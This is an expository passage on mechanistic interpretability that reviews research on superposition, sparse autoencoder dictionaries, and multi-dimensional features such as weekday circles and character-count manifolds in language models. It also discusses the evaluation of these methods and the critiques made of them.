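The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most values to zero, and λ sets its strength. The decoder has the form of the superposition equation, so each vᵢ is a candidate feature direction, and the vᵢ together form a dictionary in the sense of sparse coding.

The penalty shrinks the recovered values. If a single feature with value a is active, the best z minimises (a − z)² + λz, so z = a − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder returns 0.9 for a true value of 1, and 0 for any value below 0.1. Newer designs instead limit the number of active entries directly.

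In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose sparse autoencoders partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is only about as powerful as an MLP layer. They applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 entries in detail.

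Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activity of a language model's MLP neurons into a dictionary, with entries for Arabic script and DNA sequences among others. They argue that the typical entry is interpretable, and that several entries have specific effects on the model's output and do not correspond to any single neuron. This supports the idea that the MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons, but it is not direct evidence about the residual stream.

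### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. For each dictionary, on average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary still had about 12 million live entries, far more than the width of any residual stream.

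For 82% of a random sample of entries, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry, so the entries were not just copies of neurons. Some also responded to the same thing in very different contexts, as additivity requires. One entry was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

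Templeton and colleagues then clamped entries to high or low values. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge entry to ten times its highest natural value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another entry was active on many kinds of programming error, but not on typos in English prose. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the fault were not there. Raising an entry for addition made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

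These values are well outside the normal range, so the experiments show what a direction can do but not what it usually does. Setting an active entry to zero is a more relevant test. In one example, the model is given a sentence in which John wants to be alone and has to predict whether he feels sad or happy. Removing an entry for wanting to be alone or an entry for sadness affected the answer "sad" the most. Several of the most active entries, such as one for the word "be" in "want to be", had less effect.

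The dictionary entries deviate from perpendicularity in a systematic way. Entries close in direction to the Golden Gate Bridge entry were about other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz. Those further away were about places such as Lake Tahoe, and then tourist attractions in other countries. However, some of the overlap may come from the autoencoder, which can divide one feature among several similar entries.

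### The number of entries is not a count of features

Researchers choose the number of entries before training. Bricken and colleagues got dictionaries of very different sizes from the same 512 neurons, so the size alone can't tell us how many features there are. Counting the live entries doesn't solve the problem, because their meanings change with the size of the dictionary:

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Entries for "San Francisco" |
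|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11 |

The eleven entries represent more specific versions of the same concept. The model may have eleven features, or one feature that the autoencoder splits into eleven.

The sparsity penalty can itself create extra dictionary entries. When two features occur together, representing them with one combined entry incurs a smaller penalty than using a separate entry for each, as in the two-pixel example of sparse coding. If the combination is common, training may add that entry, and the dictionary will then have three entries for the model's two features.

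Dictionaries can also be too small. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A concept had a 50% chance of getting its own entry when its frequency in the training data was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live entries. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. But the model may not need a separate feature for every concept. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" are together enough to identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features, but thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude too few.

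### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

Interpretable dictionary entries and successful interventions would be better evidence if dictionaries with the wrong directions failed the same tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) checked whether they do, first on artificial data and then on real models.

The artificial data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. Each autoencoder had the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (one found three of the 3,200). The fourth, which keeps exactly the 20 largest values for each input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, the fourth design found 43% and the others only 7–9%, almost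 all of them common features.

This setting is very crowded. The formula that Li and colleagues cite for sparse recovery, 2k ln(m/k), gives about 200 dimensions for recovering 20 of 3,200 features, even when the directions are known. One design still learned the directions almost perfectly, so the task was possible and the other three failed at it. *SynthSAEBench* similarly reports that no tested design was perfect on data built to satisfy the linear hypothesis. It also reports that autoencoders based on matching pursuit improved their reconstructions by exploiting interference, without learning the true features. Their lower prediction loss in Vompa's experiment is therefore not evidence that they found better directions.

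For the test on a real model, Korznikov and colleagues used the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries with 73,728 entries. They gave each entry a random direction and allowed training to move it by at most 37 degrees. The restricted dictionaries scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
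| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting when an entry is active from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Such scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own feature directions. With tens of thousands of entries, some will match a given concept by chance, and the encoder could still learn which texts should activate each entry.

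A direction within 37 degrees of a random start can still partly align with a true feature. It can have the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is any direction perpendicular to it. If u is a true feature direction, the overlap with that feature is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in this space. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Learning the directions therefore does make a difference, but the usual tests barely detect it until the directions are completely fixed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

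### The unexplained part

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Some of this is due to shrunken values and some to features missing from the dictionaries. Some may be structure that does not fit the equation, and Templeton and colleagues think features with more than one dimension are quite plausible. They also cite work by Wes Gurnee, who found that the errors affect the model's output in unexpected ways, so we can't assume the unexplained variance is harmless noise.

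If most features are rare, a dictionary could explain nearly all the variance and still omit most features. A feature active on one token in a million contributes only about four millionths as much to the variance as an equally strong feature active half the time.

### Sparse probes on neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether features share MLP neurons. They trained probes to detect more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and limited each probe to a few neurons. If a feature has its own neuron, a probe that uses only that neuron should work well. In early layers, probes for many features needed a combination of several polysemantic neurons. In middle layers, some features that depend on wider context seemed to have dedicated neurons. The early-layer result is what superposition predicts for neurons, but the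 evidence is indirect because polysemantic neurons have other possible causes.

Bricken and colleagues propose another cause of polysemantic neurons, which comes from next-token prediction. Suppose a text has one of four equally likely features, each followed by a different token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron detects only the first feature, the average loss is 0.82. If it responds to the first two and leaves the model to guess between their tokens, the loss is 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron is better even though only one feature is present at a time. They also trained models with activations so sparse that superposition was impossible, and still found polysemantic neurons.

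### Interference and model width

If features interfere, a wider model should make smaller errors. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this idea to explain why language models' loss falls so regularly as they get larger, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*.

One study adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues by making some features much more common than others. When the network stored only the most common features, its loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/iᵅ, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/dᵅ⁻¹, where d is the number of dimensions. When the network stored all the features in overlapping directions, the loss came mainly from interference. An active feature j adds an error proportional to wᵢ · wⱼ to the reading of feature i, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the features' directions, and the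 loss counts the square of that error. For well-spread directions the squared overlap is about 1/d, so the loss falls as 1/d. This 1/d scaling held for a wide range of feature frequencies, but not for extremely uneven ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction that loss falls as 1/d, where d is the model's width, on four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/d. After subtracting a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, the remaining loss fell as 1/d to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would therefore reduce the remaining loss by about 47%, compared with the predicted 50%.

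The alternative in which a model stores only common features fits the data much worse. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so the toy model would then predict an exponent near 0, and width would hardly affect the loss. But there is little evidence for superposition of more abstract features. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions must have overlapping directions, and random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/d. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate, but they did not measure it separately. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support an interpretation of the output matrix but do not show what causes the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics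 change.

### Reading the signs of single coordinates

A result from Nalagatla and colleagues seems to make the search for special directions unnecessary. Their method, Bag of Dims, presents each word in the vocabulary to a model by itself and records only whether each coordinate of the hidden state is positive or negative. For each category, such as animals, they compared about 50 example words with the rest of the vocabulary. A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other words scores (1 + 0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.8. They kept all coordinates that scored at least 0.75 and rated each word by the share of these coordinates that had the expected sign.

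On four models, including Qwen 3.5-4B, this method separated the 175 categories from the other words with an average AUC between 0.995 and 1.000. On Gemma 3 4B, tested with words left out of the examples, the AUC was 0.990, compared with 0.971 for the best single entry of a trained sparse autoencoder. Random-weight copies of three of the models had almost no coordinates that passed the threshold, so the pattern came from training.

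The signs also affect what the models do. Reducing the final hidden state to its signs preserved 56% to 94% of top-5 next-token accuracy, while shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced that accuracy to zero. Flipping a category's signs made its words less likely, but only when at least 200 to 500 coordinates were changed. Forcing the signs towards the expected pattern did not make the words more likely. To make them more likely, Nalagatla and colleagues needed a nearly separate set of coordinates, which they took from the output matrix.

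This challenges the view that single coordinates carry no useful information, but it is a weaker challenge to feature directions because comparing signs roughly measures the angle between vectors. Along randomly chosen axes, two vectors θ degrees apart have the same sign in a fraction of about 1 − θ/180 of their coordinates, so perpendicular vectors agree in about half and vectors 60 degrees apart in about two thirds. With the 2,560 coordinates of Qwen 3.5-4B, chance changes these fractions by only about one percentage point. If words in a category have similar hidden states, their signs will therefore agree unusually often whichever axes we use. Applying a random rotation before taking the signs would test whether the model's own axes matter.

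Nalagatla and colleagues say that their result does not refute superposition. They trained versions of the original toy model in which two to four features shared each dimension, and sign patterns identified 88–100% of the stored features, as many as dot products with the feature directions did. They also argue that the number of perpendicular directions need not limit the number of concepts, because d coordinates allow 3ᵈ − 1 patterns if each coordinate can be positive, negative or irrelevant. But a coordinate has only one sign, so two patterns that require opposite signs in the same coordinates cannot both be fully present. The main test avoided such conflicts by using single words. In running text, where a hidden state represents many things at once, the average AUC fell to between 0.82 and 0.96.

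## Features that need more than one dimension

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders look for single directions, so they return them even when a model stores a feature in a plane or along a curve. To find such structures, researchers first need a way to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from two separate one-dimensional features plotted together.

### When a feature is irreducible

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its axes splits its values into either statistically independent parts, like latitude and longitude, or a mixture. In a mixture, some share of the values lies entirely in a smaller subspace, such as a line within a plane. Dog breeds are a mixture because no two breeds are active together.

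Points spread evenly around a unit circle pass this test. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, so the two are dependent. They remain dependent after any rotation, because rotating the circle gives the same circle. The distribution isn't a mixture either, since a line crosses a circle in at most two points.

Seven weekdays at the corners of a heptagon are a less clear case. A line through two corners contains two sevenths of the probability, so seven exact points are a mixture by the strict definition. But hidden states scatter around such points, and in practice Engels and colleagues use two graded scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information (a measure of dependence) between the two coordinates over 1,000 rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first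 and low on the second.

### Circles for weekdays and months

A sparse autoencoder can describe a circle with dictionary entries for its axes, but then several entries must be active at most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training tends to produce many entries that point to different parts of the circle, and neighbouring entries overlap. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped entries by cosine similarity, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

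In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, researchers found the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century arranged in order around circles. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores, though the months ranked 105th when the scores were combined another way. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, the directions of second and third greatest variation. The circle's radius varied with the first component, which measured how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

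Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". A circle suits this task because adding two days is always the same rotation, while on a line the step from Sunday to Monday would go backwards.

| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
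| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Random guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

They then changed the starting day inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the token for the day, they fitted a map from the five main components of the hidden state to a circle. They moved the state to another day's point on that circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole hidden state from a question about the other day, and it usually worked better than copying only the five main components. The effect faded from about layer 15, because by then the models had copied the day to the final token.

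In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, intervening on the fitted circle made the model favor the new answer over the old one by average odds of about 13 to 1. Intervening on the plane the autoencoder found without labels gave about 7 to 1. When both were applied to layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave about 10 to 1, while the fitted circle left the two answers about even. Moving the state to points inside and outside the circle showed that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

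These experiments show that the plane carries enough information to determine the day, but not that the models use only the plane, since the intervention removed any other copy of the information.

### A stricter hypothesis, and a reply

Engels and colleagues propose a multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis. The hidden state is still a sum over sparse features, but each feature's value can now be a short list of numbers, and a matrix Vᵢ replaces the single direction vᵢ:

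x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + … + Vₘfₘ(t).

The features must be irreducible, and the subspaces they occupy must be nearly perpendicular.

They describe the multi-dimensional version as stricter than the one-dimensional version, even though it allows more kinds of features. We can always rewrite a feature in a plane as two one-dimensional features along the plane's axes, so any hidden state that fits the new equation also fits the old one. The reverse isn't true, because the one-dimensional version doesn't require us to group dependent values into one feature.

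Circular features are compatible with describing activations as sums of feature directions. We can describe the days of the week as seven binary features, each with its own direction in the plane. Neighbouring directions are 51 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.62, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.8 could still detect any one day. But these directions are no longer nearly perpendicular, and this description leaves out the order of the days.

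Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the toy-models paper had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Olah considers the second much more fundamental. Linearity requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's contribution changes only its intensity. Most interpretability work could continue with little change if features had several dimensions, but researchers would have to rethink basic matters, such as how to interpret weights, if features were not linear in this sense.

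Scaling restricts the shapes a feature can have. Each point on the curve must lie on a ray from the origin. Moving along the ray changes the feature's intensity but not its meaning, so a change of meaning requires a change of angle. The cone that Engels and colleagues found has this form. A probe for "Tuesday" follows one ray, so its success is still evidence of linearity. However, a continuous cone contains infinitely many rays, and there is no obvious reason to call only some of them features.

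Olah suggests testing for continuity. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, it makes more sense to describe the days of the week as one multi-dimensional feature than as seven separate ones. Engels and colleagues ran a similar experiment with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday.

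### Counting characters along a curve

The most detailed example of a curved feature comes from predicting where lines end in text with a limited line width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the allowed width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

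Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Mathematicians call such a curve a one-dimensional manifold, because one number is enough to specify a position on it. Although a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, the model doesn't store the count as a single number times a fixed direction.

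Removing these six dimensions greatly increased the model's prediction error only where the next token was a line break. Within these dimensions, replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

The reasons for the extra dimensions come from how the model uses the count:

- On a single ray, 150 distinguishable counts would need either very small steps or a very long vector for the highest counts. Normalisation makes this worse because it removes differences in length.
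- The model has to compare the count with the line width. If both lie on a line, a dot product just multiplies them, and the result keeps growing instead of peaking when they are close. For two points on a circle at angles a and b, the dot product is cos(a − b), which is largest when they match.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that make this comparison. These heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and they respond when the end of the line is near. One head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish the two.

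Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Fitting the counts into six makes the curve ripple. The directions for nearby counts are similar, but as the counts get further apart, the dot products between their directions become negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by taking points on a circle that were similar only to their neighbours and finding the best approximation in five dimensions. The ripples are a form of interference that varies regularly with the distance between counts.

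The curve can also be described with ordinary features. A dictionary trained on the model contained ten entries for the character count, each active over a range such as 35–55 or 45–65. The ranges overlap and widen at higher counts. Usually two entries are active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them. Adding up their contributions reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near the ten directions.

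According to Gurnee and colleagues, both descriptions are valid, but the one with separate entries is needlessly complicated because it replaces a single rotation with a large table of connections between count entries and width entries. They call this a "complexity tax." However, the entries led them to the curve after they had made little progress with probes alone. Dictionaries of different sizes also divided the curve in similar ways, apart from some entries that split according to line width, so the division isn't an arbitrary product of one training run.

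### Does the placement of directions carry information?

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel argues that even a perfect dictionary of features would leave out the information in how their directions are arranged. If the arrangement carried no information, a map of the directions should look random. But such maps contain many recognisable clusters, and when a larger dictionary splits an entry, the new entries stay close together. Mendel thinks the striking fact about the weekdays is the order of their directions, not their similarity.

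Mendel argues that a list of all the directions, with a description of each entry, would be a huge table of numbers that explains no more than the model's own weights do. Mendel also suspects that circles are only the easiest cases to notice, since they fit into two dimensions and researchers had already seen them in small networks trained on arithmetic.

The gap might require an addition to the hypothesis or a different theory. Mendel imagines a space where distance measures difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would lie near other sentences about boats and near others about blue things. Clusters would form, and a sparse autoencoder might find "blue" and "boat", even though the clusters were only a consequence of organising the space by distance. The success of sparse autoencoders would then be weak evidence that directions are the basic units.

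Mendel considers the superposition description insufficient even if it also lists the correlations between features. Prieto and colleagues tested how much correlations can produce by themselves. For each passage from Wikipedia, their network takes a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in it and compresses that list into 1,000 or fewer dimensions. The network had no task that involved the calendar.

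The months still formed a circle. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the same circle appears in the word lists before training. The months' directions overlapped, but a linear decoder recovered their values with an R² of 0.98. With 200 dimensions, words also clustered by subject. These clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

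Overlap helped the network most with rarer words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In 81% of real passages containing the word, interference from the other words improved the reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative constant and the ReLU filtered out the interference, so the network did not output "Beatles".

Whether features can occur together can also determine where a network places them. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) trained the original toy model on two groups of 20 features, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. Within a 12-dimensional space, the network placed the two groups in perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces. Huang and Hahn compare such a group to an irreducible feature. Under Engels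 and colleagues' definition, though, features that never occur together look more like the dog breeds, which are reducible.

### Presence and value

Correlations can't explain every circle. Small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, form circles even when no pair of numbers is more common than another. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, such as the word "December", from value-coding features, which record a quantity, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle.

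Prieto and colleagues demonstrated the second kind with a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities, for example, that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so the data contained no correlations to copy. A linear probe fitted on some cities still predicted the map positions of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the two coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed only those two.

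If we list a thousand features, one per city, the arrangement of their directions looks like extra information, but listing just two features, longitude and latitude, would fully explain it. Some of the structure Mendel describes may therefore come from using the wrong list of features. By the same reasoning, a circle would be two value-coding features, cosine and sine, although Engels and colleagues would count these as one because they depend on each other.

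It isn't clear which explanation applies to the circles in language models. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months but does no better than chance on the calendar questions, so its circles probably did not arise from that arithmetic. Correlations are a plausible source. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use their circles to calculate, which fits value coding better, but the circles could have formed from correlations before the models learned to calculate with them.

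Defenders of superposition still have to show that their account carries over from word lists to language models. A word list can contain both January and February, but a single token names only one month. Prieto and colleagues also have no complete theory of when a network uses interference and when it filters it out. Mendel, on the other side, has not offered a theory that predicts how feature directions are arranged. Mendel's case would be stronger if researchers found structure that affects a model's output and that neither correlations nor a better list of features can explain.

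### Codes that use magnitude

Circles and curves still roughly fit Olah's two conditions, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that doesn't fit them in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks are an older type that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single hidden state.

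If every symbol had a separate direction for each position, the network would need 270 directions. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, instead used about 30 directions and marked the position by size. As a simplified example, suppose the first token has a scale of 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence B, A, B then becomes

1 × B + 0.1 × A + 0.01 × B = 1.01 × B + 0.1 × A.

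The network outputs the strongest token, B, and subtracts 1 × B. Now A is the strongest, and after the network subtracts 0.1 × A, only the last B remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. It resembles storing many binary features in one coordinate as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and depends on numerical precision in the same way.

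The state is still a sum of vectors, but "B in first position" and "B in third position" share a direction, and scaling a vector changes the position it represents, not its intensity. Linear and ordinary non-linear probes both failed to decode the whole sequence at once from the 64-dimensional networks.

Csordás and colleagues tested three accounts of the code by using each to swap tokens in the hidden state and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence:

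| Hidden dimensions | A subspace for each position | A subspace for each pair of neighbours | A scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The larger networks used linear subspaces, so a lack of space seems to favor the onion code. The large networks' high scores in the last column are less informative. Csordás and colleagues suspect that adjustable scales can imitate the way these networks fill their subspaces one after another.

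This is a counterexample to the claim that all neural networks store everything along separate directions, but it is not evidence that language models use onion codes. The task only requires retrieving the tokens in order, while a transformer layer may need any feature at any time. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they point out that language models also have far more features than dimensions, so the same pressure could exist in them.

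### Curves in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders remain the main tool for finding features, and each of their entries represents a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe three possible outcomes when the underlying feature is curved. In compact capture, a small fixed group of entries acts as a coordinate system for the whole curve. In shattering, each entry covers its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, which lies between the two, many entries cover overlapping stretches.

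On artificial data with 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, the outcome depended on how many entries could be active at once. Compact capture was best at about four. Fewer led to shattering, and more led to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution in features such as temperature, colour and years. Reconstructing a curve took many more entries than the number of dimensions it occupied. Some entries for years responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others followed the decade. Goodfire, the company where much of the team works, summarised the work in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which describes one temperature entry for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other.

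Each of these labels is accurate, but none shows that the entries belong to one scale. This may also explain why steering with a single entry often works poorly, since moving in a straight line soon leaves the curve.

Binary features don't have this problem because they use only two points, with no curve to follow between them. Bhalla and colleagues model the hidden state as a sum of points on curved surfaces, and the original equation is the special case where every surface is a ray.

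Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model how a dictionary divides its entries among features. One entry reconstructs a binary feature completely, so in their simplified model a dictionary with N entries represents the N most common binary features. If a feature lies on a circle, however, extra entries can keep reducing the error. In one simulation with a single curved feature among many binary ones, a dictionary of 100 million entries represented only 3 million features, because nearly all the other entries went to the curved one, leaving none for the rarer binary features.

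Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. When they varied the intensity as well as the angle, as in Engels and colleagues' cones, extra entries soon stopped helping.

It can be hard to tell whether an entry stands for a binary feature or a stretch of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways to group entries for colours, weekdays and temperature. Cosine similarity between directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate the three. Statistics on which entries tended to be active together, or tended not to be, worked much better. Bhalla and colleagues also used them to find a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.
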